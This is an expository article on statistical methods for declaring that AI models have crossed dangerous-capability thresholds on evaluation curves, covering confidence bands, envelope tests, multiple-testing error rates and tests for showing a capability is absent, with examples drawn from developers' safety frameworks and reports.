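# Declaring a capability threshold crossed on an evaluation curve: global envelope tests, simultaneous bands and pointwise bands

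## Capability curves, thresholds and the two kinds of band

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as repair a piece of software or break into a simulated network. Evaluators used to summarize most of these tests with one number, the share of tasks the model solved. That number depends on how much work they let the model do before stopping it, and many now publish a capability curve instead. The curve shows how the score changes with the number of tokens the model may use (the word fragments it reads and writes), the number of attempts it gets, the computing power used to train it, or the release date of successive models.

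Safety policies and risk assessments often depend on whether a capability has reached a set level. Applying such a threshold to a capability curve produces claims such as "the model reaches 50% at 4 million tokens". Every curve comes from a limited number of test runs, so these claims can be wrong by chance, and how often they are wrong depends on the statistical procedure used.

### A score that depends on the budget

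McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) plotted such curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* for seven benchmarks and up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five benchmarks under two conditions. In one, the model received only a neutral acknowledgement after submitting an answer. In the other, it was told whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Each model completed five runs, called trajectories, per task in each condition. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, the team reused earlier AISI data, which also had five trajectories per task but only with feedback on success.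 Ten models had attempted one of these benchmarks and five had attempted the other.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Token cap per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medicine | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 5 million |
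| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking challenges | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One long simulated network attack | 1, in 32 steps | 100 million |

The five main benchmarks had token caps one to three orders of magnitude above their usual defaults, which raised scores substantially on some of them. Raising the FrontierMath cap from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points across models, while raising the SWE-Bench Pro cap from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3.

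The team built each curve from single trajectories. Write $s_i$ for the final credited score of trajectory $i$, and $\kappa_i$ for the number of tokens it had used when it first attained that score. The trajectory then counts as zero until $\kappa_i$ and as $s_i$ from there on:

$$S_i(t) = s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The curve is the average of these step functions over all $N$ trajectories:

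$$S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(t)$$

This example uses four invented trajectories with a cap of 10 million tokens. Trajectory A reaches the right answer after 200,000 tokens, B after 1 million and C after 4 million. D never reaches it.

| Tokens used | A | B | C | D | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
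| 4 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The rule has a slightly odd effect on benchmarks that give partial credit, such as HealthBench, which grades answers against a doctor's checklist. Because $s_i$ is the best score among all of a trajectory's submissions, a trajectory that earns 0.3 early on and 0.6 at 2 million tokens contributes nothing to the curve before 2 million tokens and 0.6 afterwards.

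A curve built this way never falls. Every point on it is computed from the same trajectories, so errors at neighbouring points tend to be positively correlated, and a lucky batch of runs raises a long stretch of the curve at once. The scoring rule gives a trajectory credit if any of its up to 999 submissions is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in the condition without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

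These are all elicitation curves, which plot one model's score against the budget, meaning the number of tokens or attempts that evaluators spend on drawing the capability out. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is only a lower bound on what the model can do, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a plain-language account of the same research. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones without a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

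### Thresholds and first crossings

A threshold $c$ is the score that a report or policy sets for reaching a capability level. The first crossing is the smallest budget, or the earliest release, at which the true curve is at or above $c$. In the table above, with $c$ at 0.50, the observed curve reaches the threshold at 1 million tokens.

The true curve in that definition is the average over an unlimited number of the model's trajectories, all run under the same rules. Evaluators see only an estimate of it. If trajectory B had needed 3 million tokens instead of 1 million, the observed crossing would have moved to 3 million, even though the model was the same.

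McFadyen and colleagues use a rule of this type. They define the "onset point" as the first token budget at which cumulative success exceeds 5%, and they find that newer models tend to have earlier onset points. They use the onset point only to describe the observed curve. Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold set by policy is a stronger claim, even when it uses the same calculation, because it concerns the true curve.

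A curve may also never cross the threshold. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) deals with a related problem, where a model trained with reinforcement learning starts ahead of its base model but falls behind as both get more attempts. The paper defines the first such loss as the smallest number of attempts at which the trained model's true score is lower, and sets it to infinity if that never happens. The same convention suits thresholds, so a curve that stays below $c$ has its first crossing at infinity.

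### Confidence intervals, pointwise bands and simultaneous bands

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty of a single estimate. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, drawn at random from a large pool, once each with a budget of 4 million tokens, and solves 62. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is about 0.049. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 0.52 to 0.72. If evaluators repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true score at 4 million tokens.

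Computing a confidence interval at each of 50 budgets and joining the ends of the intervals produces a shaded strip called a pointwise band. Each interval has its stated coverage at its own budget, but the band has no stated probability of containing the whole curve.

Readers rarely interpret a pointwise band as a set of separate intervals. Zivich, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons*, observe that a shaded region around a curve implicitly conveys a region for the whole function, even when it consists only of separate intervals. They write for epidemiologists, but the arithmetic is general. If two estimates are independent, their 95% intervals both contain the true values only about 90% of the time. Points on an elicitation curve are far from independent, which reduces the loss of coverage, but the plot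 doesn't show by how much. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) describes the joint coverage of a pointwise band as unknown and usually much lower than the stated level.

A simultaneous band contains the whole true curve with a stated probability, such as 95%. If the true curve falls outside the band at even one budget out of 50, the whole band counts as a failure. A simultaneous band therefore has to be wider than a pointwise one. In one example from Zivich and colleagues, which plots the effect of an HIV treatment against patients' initial immune cell counts, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 for the pointwise band to about 2.80 for the simultaneous band, making it about 43% wider. Both bands use the same data and have the same central line.

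The two kinds of band look alike on the page, and some shaded strips are neither kind. McFadyen and colleagues plot success against the number of submissions in one figure, and in another against the total token budget, with a separate line for each number of parallel attempts. In both figures, the shading extends one standard error either side of an average over models. It shows how precisely the data estimate that average, with roughly two-thirds coverage at each point, and gives no interval for any one model's curve. Checking whether the shading clears a threshold would therefore reveal little about whether a particular model had cleared it.

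### False positives, one at a time and in families

A false positive, or type I error, occurs when a test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. The null hypothesis is the default assumption being tested, here usually that the model's true score is below $c$, so a false positive means declaring a threshold reached when it has not been. The false-positive rate is the probability of this error. If evaluators choose one budget in advance and declare a crossing only when the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval is above $c$, the rate is at most about 2.5%, because half of the 5% comes from intervals that lie entirely below the true score.

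When evaluators test many budgets, they need an error rate for the whole set. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false declaration across all the budgets tested. Suppose a model's true curve stays below $c$ at all ten budgets in a study. If the evaluators declare a crossing at any of them, they have made a family-wise error, and declaring crossings at three budgets still counts as only one.

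This is the right rate to control when a single false declaration is enough to cause harm. A developer that restricts a model's release because its curve mistakenly seemed to cross the threshold at one budget is harmed by that mistake, whatever the results at the other nine. Missing a real crossing is also harmful, possibly much more so where the capability is dangerous, and lowering the false-positive rate with the same data generally makes such misses more common.

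### Envelopes

A confidence band surrounds an estimate, and the evaluator checks whether the threshold line lies outside the band. An envelope instead surrounds the curves expected if a null hypothesis were true, so the evaluator checks whether the observed curve stays inside it.

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model does better than its predecessor. They could take as their null hypothesis that the two have the same true curve, simulate many studies under that hypothesis, and shade the range where the simulated curves fall. That range is an envelope, and they could draw it before running the new model. A confidence band for the new model is centred on its results, so they would have to run it first. The documentation of the software package *GET* (2019), however, uses "global envelope" for confidence bands as well.

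Envelopes come from spatial statistics, the study of how points such as trees in a forest are arranged. A researcher computes a summary of the pattern at every distance, such as how many neighbours a tree has within 1 metre, 2 metres and so on, and compares the resulting curve with curves from simulated forests in which trees are placed at random. Myllymäki, Mrkvička and colleagues (2013), in *Global envelope tests for spatial processes*, trace the method to two independent publications of 1977, one by Brian Ripley and the other by Julian Besag and Peter Diggle. In *Simple Monte Carlo Tests for Spatial Pattern*, Besag and Diggle (1977) said they did not intend to recommend specific tests and stressed that the general approach was valuable at a preliminary stage of analysis.

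With 99 simulations and an envelope that runs from the lowest to the highest simulated value at each distance, a truly random forest has a 2% chance of falling outside the envelope at one distance fixed beforehand. Ripley noted that the chance is higher over a whole range of distances. Myllymäki and colleagues put it at about 36% in an example from cell biology.

For decades many users overlooked the warning. Loosmore and Ford (2006), in *Statistical Inference Using the G or K Point Pattern Spatial Statistics*, list 15 ecological studies from 1997 to 2005 that attached a confidence level, mostly 95% or 99%, to pointwise envelopes. They also object to using the envelopes to identify the distances at which a pattern departs from randomness, because the curves are cumulative. The value at 10 metres includes everything within 5 metres, so a curve can lie outside the envelope at a distance where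 nothing unusual is happening. An elicitation curve is also cumulative, since its value at 10 million tokens includes every task the model had solved by 1 million.

Myllymäki and colleagues define a global envelope test as one that rejects the null hypothesis if any part of the observed curve falls outside the envelope. Such a test is usable because the analyst sets its error rate in advance for the whole curve. A global envelope therefore differs from a pointwise envelope in much the same way that a simultaneous band differs from a pointwise band.

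### A band clears a line

In a hypothetical evaluation report, a figure shows a rising curve inside a shaded strip labelled "95% confidence", and a horizontal line marks a threshold of 50%. The lower edge of the strip is above the line from 4 million tokens up to the cap of 10 million.

Once the band clears the 50% line, the evaluators could report that the model scores at least 50% at 10 million tokens, that it reaches 50% somewhere in the tested range, or that it first does so at 4 million. If they chose 10 million tokens before seeing any results, an ordinary interval at that budget supports the first claim. An ordinary interval doesn't support the 4 million figure in the same way, because they found that figure by looking along the band. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), which studies how accuracy changes when a model produces several answers and a scoring rule picks one, points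 out that a budget which looks best among many pointwise intervals is best "by selection as much as by accuracy". With a simultaneous band, conclusions about the curve stay valid even if the budget is picked after the band is drawn, whatever rule is used to pick it. You can't tell from the band's label which kind it is.

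## Turning a report's sentence into a testable claim

AI developers usually announce a threshold decision in a single sentence or one cell of a table. To test that claim statistically, a reader needs a measured score, a numerical threshold and the range of budgets the claim covers. Few recent declarations include all three. The right test also depends on whether the claim is that the score reached the threshold at some budget or that it stayed below the threshold at every budget.

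### What developers declare

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds tracked capability levels for significant risks that may appear at lower levels of capability. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026), a company announcement, describes the tracked levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Each critical level has an alert threshold, meant to flag that a model might reach that level before the company's next full assessment. Google DeepMind may base an alert threshold on evaluation results, expert assessments or other information, so it need not be a score.

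The alert threshold works as a buffer. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that if a model stays below it, the company can assume that no model developed before the next round of testing will reach the critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan may include changing the alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the critical level is still distant. A statistical test needs a threshold that evaluators set before seeing the results, so a revised threshold can apply only to later tests.

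In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. The model had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of a cybersecurity benchmark, but none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. The company reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on a scale normalized to human results, up from 1.04 for its predecessor. Google DeepMind placed this average below the alert threshold for research capabilities, but the model card gives neither a number for the threshold nor an interval for the score.

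Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses critical and tracked levels separately for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of control. For cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, it assesses only critical levels.

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model meets the Critical threshold if either of two conditions holds:

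- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets from start to finish.

Neither condition is a score on a curve. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) declared the model its first to reach this level. OpenAI was more guarded in an announcement about cyber capabilities, where it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical capabilities.

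Anthropic likewise could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give a dangerous level of help with weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company released the model under ASL-3, the third tier of its safeguards. According to the website gentic.news, Anthropic has since concluded that Claude Mythos 5 meets its threshold for known kinds of biological weapon but not for novel ones, and has applied protections for both.

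### Declarations that rest on no curve

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument depended on the model being unable to take over the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, examines the evidence for this in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

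Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations, scoring too close to the top for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

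Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question.

METR points out that these answers are compatible with any probability from 0% to 50%. It recommends adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage. It also doubts that staff can judge such things accurately, because it struggled to get calibrated answers to similar questions in its own trials on software developers. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and METR thinks this could have nudged them towards ruling it out.

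METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it relied on its own evaluation results and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of science. A larger survey would have measured staff opinion more precisely, but no interval computed from the answers covers the uncertainty that matters, which is whether those opinions are right.

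In a 2025 blog post, *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the security company Irregular proposes sorting tasks by difficulty, plotting the model's success rate at each difficulty level as a curve, and choosing a success rate in advance, such as 10%. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses that rate. Unlike an elicitation curve, this curve normally falls from left to right. Irregular recommends running each evaluation several times because models perform inconsistently, but its method has no step for handling uncertainty about where the crossing occurs.

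That uncertainty can be large. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts at difficulty level 4 and 1 of 20 at level 5. The observed rates are 15% and 5%, so the curve crosses 10% between the two levels. But a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would succeed three or more times in 20 about 32% of the time, and at most once about 39% of the time, so the data don't establish that the model is above 10% at level 4 or below it at level 5.

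### Five claims and their null hypotheses

Here $\theta(b)$ is the model's true score at budget $b$, and $c$ is the threshold as before. A report that compares a curve with a threshold or another curve usually makes one of the five claims below. Evaluators support a claim by rejecting its opposite, so the opposite is the null hypothesis. The last column shows whether the error rate has to cover several budgets at once.

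| Claim | What the report asserts | Null hypothesis | Simultaneous control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | The model reaches $c$ at $b_0$, a budget the evaluators named in advance | $\theta(b_0) < c$ | No |
| Reached somewhere | The model reaches $c$ at one or more budgets in the range | $\theta(b) < c$ at every budget in the range | Yes |
| Below everywhere | The model stays below $c$ at every budget in the range | $\theta(b) \ge c$ at one or more budgets in the range | No |
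| Crossing interval | The model first reaches $c$ after $b_1$ and no later than $b_2$ | $\theta(b) \ge c$ at some budget up to $b_1$, or $\theta(b) < c$ at every budget after $b_1$ up to $b_2$ | Not if the evaluators named $b_1$ and $b_2$ in advance and test for $c$ at $b_2$ alone |
| Different curve | The model's curve differs from a reference curve $r$ | $\theta(b) = r(b)$ at every budget in the range | Yes |

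To see how the claims can differ, suppose a model attempts 100 randomly drawn tasks once at each of five budgets, and the threshold is 50%. The next table gives one-sided 95% bounds. Each lies 1.645 standard errors from the estimate and falls on the wrong side of the true score in about 5% of repeated studies.

| Budget (tokens) | Observed score | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
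| 2 million | 38% | 30.0% | 46.0% |
| 4 million | 52% | 43.8% | 60.2% |
| 8 million | 61% | 53.0% | 69.0% |
| 16 million | 66% | 58.2% | 73.8% |

If the evaluators chose the budget of 16 million tokens before the study, the lower bound of 58.2% supports the fixed-budget claim at that budget, with an error rate of 5%. The remaining claims involve several tests, and their error rate depends on how the evaluators combine those tests.

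### When one rejection is enough

The null hypothesis for "reached somewhere" is that the score is below 50% at all five token budgets. It is the intersection of five null hypotheses, one for each budget. The evaluators reject it if they reject any one of the five, so its rejection region is the union of the five individual rejection regions. Statisticians call this a union-intersection test.

Each extra test adds another chance of a false rejection. Let $\alpha$ be the error rate of a single test and $m$ the number of tests. If the model never reaches the threshold, then

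$$P(\text{at least one test rejects}) \le m\alpha.$$

Running five tests at 5% each allows a family-wise error rate of up to 25%. The actual rate depends on how far the true curve lies below the threshold and how strongly the errors at different budgets are correlated. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each test at $\alpha/m$, here 1%. In the invented study, the lower bound then drops to 55.0% at 16 million tokens and 49.7% at 8 million. The result at 16 million still supports the claim that the model reaches 50% at some budget.

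If the true curve can't fall as the budget grows, a model that reaches the threshold at some budget also reaches it at the largest budget, so a single test there is enough.

The claim "different curve" has the same structure. Its null hypothesis is that the two curves agree at every budget, so a convincing gap at any one budget is enough to reject it. The evaluators therefore have to control the error rate across all budgets together. If the reference curve comes from an earlier model's test runs, they must also allow for the chance error in that curve.

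### When every test must reject

To claim "below everywhere", the evaluators test the null hypothesis at each budget that the score is at or above the threshold, and they make the claim only if every test rejects. The overall null hypothesis is a union, because it is true if the model reaches the threshold at any budget, and the rejection event is an intersection. This intersection-union test needs no adjustment for multiple testing.

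The proof is short. Suppose the claim is false. Then the true curve is at or above $c$ at one or more budgets in the range. Call one of them $b^*$. The evaluators can make the claim only if every test rejects, including the test at $b^*$, so

$$P(\text{every test rejects}) \le P(\text{the test at } b^* \text{ rejects}) \le \alpha.$$

The first inequality holds because the probability that every test rejects is at most the probability that the test at $b^*$ rejects. The second holds because the null hypothesis at $b^*$ is true, and the test there rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$.

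The proof doesn't depend on knowing where $b^*$ is or on the tests being independent, and it works equally well for five budgets, 5,000 or a continuous curve. Roger Berger set out the principle in 1982 in work on acceptance sampling, where a buyer accepts a batch of goods only if it meets all of several standards. Colin Fogarty and Dylan Small later extended a standard intersection-union procedure from single numbers to whole curves. They were working on equivalence testing, which tries to show that two things differ by no more than a small margin.

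Evaluators can therefore support "below everywhere" with one-sided 95% upper bounds computed separately at each budget, which form the upper edge of a 90% pointwise band. Using the upper edge of the usual 95% pointwise band instead gives an error rate of 2.5%. A simultaneous band would also be valid, but it is wider than this claim requires and would make a genuine absence harder to show.

An intersection-union test often misses claims that are true. If ten independent tests each had a 90% chance of rejecting correctly, all ten would do so only about 35% of the time. The loss of power is usually smaller on an elicitation curve, because errors at neighbouring budgets are correlated and rejection is difficult mainly at the largest budgets, where the score is closest to the threshold.

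The claim also doesn't extend beyond the largest budget tested. In the invented study, the upper bounds at 1 million and 2 million tokens are both below 50%, so evaluators who had chosen that range in advance could say that the model stays below the threshold at both budgets. The results at 8 million and 16 million tokens show how little they could infer from this about larger budgets.

"Crossing interval" combines the two kinds of claim. Suppose the evaluators decided in advance to test whether the first crossing lies between 2 million and 8 million tokens. They need upper bounds below 50% at 1 million and 2 million, and a lower bound of at least 50% at 8 million. The study meets all three. Since all three tests have to reject, by the proof above each can run at the 5% level. If the evaluators accepted a lower bound of at least 50% at either 4 million or 8 million as showing that the curve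 had crossed, they would have to adjust for those two tests. If they chose the ends of the interval after seeing the curve, they would need a procedure that accounts for the choice, such as a simultaneous band or a series of tests in a fixed order.

"The model first reaches 50% at 4 million tokens" is a crossing-interval claim with a very narrow interval. In this study, it means that the model is below 50% at 2 million tokens and at or above 50% at 4 million. The observed score passes 50% at 4 million, but the lower bound there is only 43.8%, so the data don't establish the claim.

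The same reasoning applies to Google DeepMind's February 2026 comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a mode that spends more computation on each answer. In the cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind found that results with Deep Think did not suggest higher capability, even at high levels of computation, and were considerably worse once the cost of that computation was taken into account. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. To show that, evaluators would have to choose a margin, say five percentage points, and establish that Deep Think's curve is less than that margin above the other curve at every budget. Because the test at each budget would have to reject a gap of at least that margin, pointwise bounds would suffice.

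### Thresholds with several conditions

Many thresholds combine several capabilities, and the two principles apply to these as well. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. If OpenAI tested each condition statistically and declared the level reached when either test rejected, it would have two chances of a false declaration and would need to adjust for them. To declare the level not reached, it would have to show that the model met neither condition. It would need no adjustment for this, because it would have to reject both the hypothesis that the model met the first condition and the hypothesis that it met the second.

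Irregular describes a more elaborate arrangement, in which an attacker can usually carry out a threat by several routes, each needing its own combination of capabilities. A model poses the risk if it has all the capabilities for at least one route. Suppose one route requires spear-phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person) and moving through a network, and another requires exploiting software flaws and avoiding detection. To show that a model can follow the first route, evaluators must establish both of its capabilities, and they can test each at the full error rate. If they would declare the risk based on either route alone, they need to adjust for having two routes.

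### Showing that a capability is absent

Developers often want to make the below-everywhere claim because it lets them release a model without further restrictions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) is built around an argument of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and the one in this template rests on the model being unable to give dangerous help with cyberattacks.

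In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided test to work out how much testing such a claim needs at a single budget. The evaluators choose a success rate $p_0$ that would be worrying, run $n$ independent trials and count $k$ successes. The null hypothesis is that the true rate $p$ is at least $p_0$. With an exact test at the 5% level, the evaluators can conclude that $p < p_0$ if a model with a success rate of exactly $p_0$ would produce $k$ or fewer successes at most 5% of the time.

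If the model never succeeds, the condition is

$$(1 - p_0)^n \le 0.05.$$

If every trial fails, ruling out a true success rate of $p_0$ or higher with 95% confidence takes 29 trials when $p_0$ is 10%, 59 when it is 5% and 299 when it is 1%. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 challenges. If those challenges were a random sample from a larger pool and the model had one attempt at each, the result would exclude only true success rates above about 21%. Google DeepMind also used its modelling of real attacks to reach its verdict on the critical level, so the verdict doesn't depend only on that number.

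A test that controls false claims of absence can still be too weak to be useful. With 59 trials and a $p_0$ of 5%, a single success rules out a conclusion of absence. A model with a true rate of 1%, well below the threshold, would produce no successes only about 55% of the time, so nearly half of all studies of such a model would fail to show that its rate is below 5%. Allowing one success raises the chance of reaching the correct conclusion to about 76% but requires 93 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

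They also propose a sequential version, in which the evaluators check the evidence as it arrives. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares $p_0$ with a lower rate $p_1$ that the evaluators would regard as safe. After $n$ trials with $k$ successes, the ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Suppose $p_0$ is 5%, $p_1$ is 1%, and the evaluators declare the capability absent once $\Lambda$ reaches 20. Each failure multiplies $\Lambda$ by about 1.04, and each success multiplies it by 0.2. If the true rate is 5% or higher, the evaluators will wrongly declare the capability absent in at most 5% of studies, however long the studies continue. $\Lambda$ reaches 20 after 73 failures with no successes. One success cancels the effect of about 39 failures but doesn't end the study. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that when the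 capability is absent, their procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees.

For evaluations of several capabilities at once, they derive two corrections, Bonferroni's and a less strict one named after Simes. Whether evaluators need a correction again depends on the claim they want to make. "All six capabilities are absent" requires all six tests to reject, so each can run at the 5% level. Evaluators need a correction if they want to list only the capabilities whose tests reject and keep the chance of any mistake in that list to at most 5%.

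The phrase "cannot rule out" means that evaluators tried to show a capability was absent and failed. In the invented study, the bounds at 4 million tokens run from 43.8% to 60.2%, so the evaluators can't reject the null hypothesis that the model has reached 50% or the null hypothesis that it hasn't. From the same data, a developer that assumes a capability is absent until someone shows it would report "not reached", while one that assumes it is present would report "cannot rule out".

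Google DeepMind has a formal designation for the cautious version. If the evidence doesn't exclude that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), the company labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies protections accordingly. It also includes a safety margin for the limits of its evaluations and threat models. On a capability curve, this would mean testing against a threshold somewhat lower than $c$. The designation can be temporary: Google DeepMind initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it later concluded from further analysis that the model had not.

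The choice of default also affects how much reason a developer has to test. A small evaluation gives wide bounds, which leave the capability in doubt. That doubt works against a developer that must show the capability is absent before relaxing its protections, but favours one that restricts a model only after someone shows the capability is present. gentic.news argues that frameworks built around a final danger threshold are biased towards "not crossed" for a related reason, and that intermediate warning levels would tilt the evidence towards caution. Whether they would depends on what a developer must prove at the warning level. If it may treat the model as below that level until tests show otherwise, a small study will still tend to favour "not crossed".

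## What scanning a pointwise band does to the error rate

The usual way to read a crossing off a pointwise band is to test each budget in turn and declare a crossing at the first one where the one-sided 95% lower bound is above the threshold. Each bound has a 5% error rate on its own, but the rule as a whole has a higher one because a lucky result at any budget is enough to declare a crossing.

The rate is highest when the model's true score is just below the threshold at every budget. Each test then wrongly rejects almost exactly 5% of the time. If the errors at the $m$ points are independent, the chance that no test rejects is $0.95^m$, so

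$$P(\text{false declaration}) = 1 - 0.95^m.$$

Many reports plot two-sided 95% bands, whose lower edge has an error rate of 2.5% at each point. Scanning that edge also inflates the error rate, but from this lower starting value.

| Independent points scanned | One-sided 95% bounds | Lower edge of a two-sided 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 22.4% |
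| 20 | 64.2% | 39.7% |

In *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, a study of methods for timing events in brain recordings, Rousselet (2024) ran uncorrected 5% tests on 15 groups of simulated data with no real effect. At least one test gave a false positive in about 54% of simulations, as the formula predicts.

False declarations are much less likely when the model is well below the threshold. If its true score is one standard error below the threshold at all ten points, each one-sided test rejects about 0.4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten rejects is about 4%. At half a standard error below, that chance rises to about 15%. The inflation is worst for curves that stay close to the threshold over a long stretch, but evaluators can't tell in advance whether their curve will do so.

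### Correlation between points

When neighbouring points share tasks or runs, their errors are correlated, so false rejections tend to occur together in the same study, where they count as one false declaration. With ten points and a true score just below the threshold, the error rate is 40% if the errors are independent, about 25% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and about 12% if the correlation is 0.9. It falls to 5% only if all ten errors are identical.

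For smooth curves, the rate depends on the length of the curve relative to its smoothness. Pataky, Vanrenterghem and Robinson (2016), in *The probability of false positives in zero-dimensional analyses*, worked this out for recordings of human movement, such as the force under a runner's foot over time. With large samples and one-sided 5% tests, their formula becomes approximately

$$P(\text{false declaration}) \approx 1 - \exp\!\left(-0.05 - 0.0685\,\frac{L}{W}\right).$$

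$L$ is the length of the curve, and $W$ measures how smooth the errors are. Averaging white noise with a bell-shaped window makes it smoother, and $W$ is the width, at half height, of the window that makes it as smooth as the errors. The error rate is about 11% when $L$ equals $W$, 32% when $L$ is five times $W$ and 52% when $L$ is ten times $W$.

Pataky and colleagues estimated the smoothness of nine public datasets and calculated the error rate for a comparison of two groups with ten recordings each. The median was 38.2%, and even the smoothest data gave 14.5%. In a small example they describe, the difference between two groups at their peaks had a p-value of 0.023, but random curves of the same smoothness would reach a difference that large somewhere along their length about 55% of the time. The p-value is correct if the researchers chose the peak as their only measure before the experiment,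 and the 55% figure is correct if they recorded whole curves without choosing a measure.

The error rate also depends on which budgets are tested. If evaluators use fresh tasks and runs at every budget, going from 10 budgets to 20 raises the error rate from 40% to 64%. If the errors vary smoothly with budget, adding budgets between the existing ones soon has little effect, because their errors are mostly the same as those at neighboring budgets. Extending the curve to much larger budgets still adds chances of a false crossing.

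The plot doesn't show how the errors at different token budgets are correlated. The width of a pointwise band at 4 million tokens depends on how much the score varies there, not on how the error there relates to the error at 2 million. Two studies could therefore publish identical bands and have very different error rates for scanning them. To work out the rate, a reader would need the results of the individual runs, or at least the correlations between budgets.

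### An envelope with a 36% error rate

The effect of scanning has been measured in spatial statistics for the pointwise envelope drawn from the lowest to the highest of 99 simulated curves. At a single distance, this envelope has a 2% error rate. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed curve is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks at that distance, so it has a 1% chance of being the highest and a 1% chance of being the lowest.

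Myllymäki and colleagues applied this envelope to the positions of 337 particles in a cell membrane. Their null hypothesis was that the particles lay at random, except that no two could be closer than a minimum distance. They inspected the curve from 6 to 125 pixels and estimated the error rate over that whole interval at about 36%. About 22 independent tests, each with an error rate of 2%, would have the same combined error rate.

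The observed curve left the envelope at several distances. The departure from the null hypothesis may have been real, since a conventional test that reduced each curve to a single number also rejected the null hypothesis (p = 0.03). But a curve would leave this envelope 36% of the time even if the null hypothesis were true, so leaving it is poor evidence by itself.

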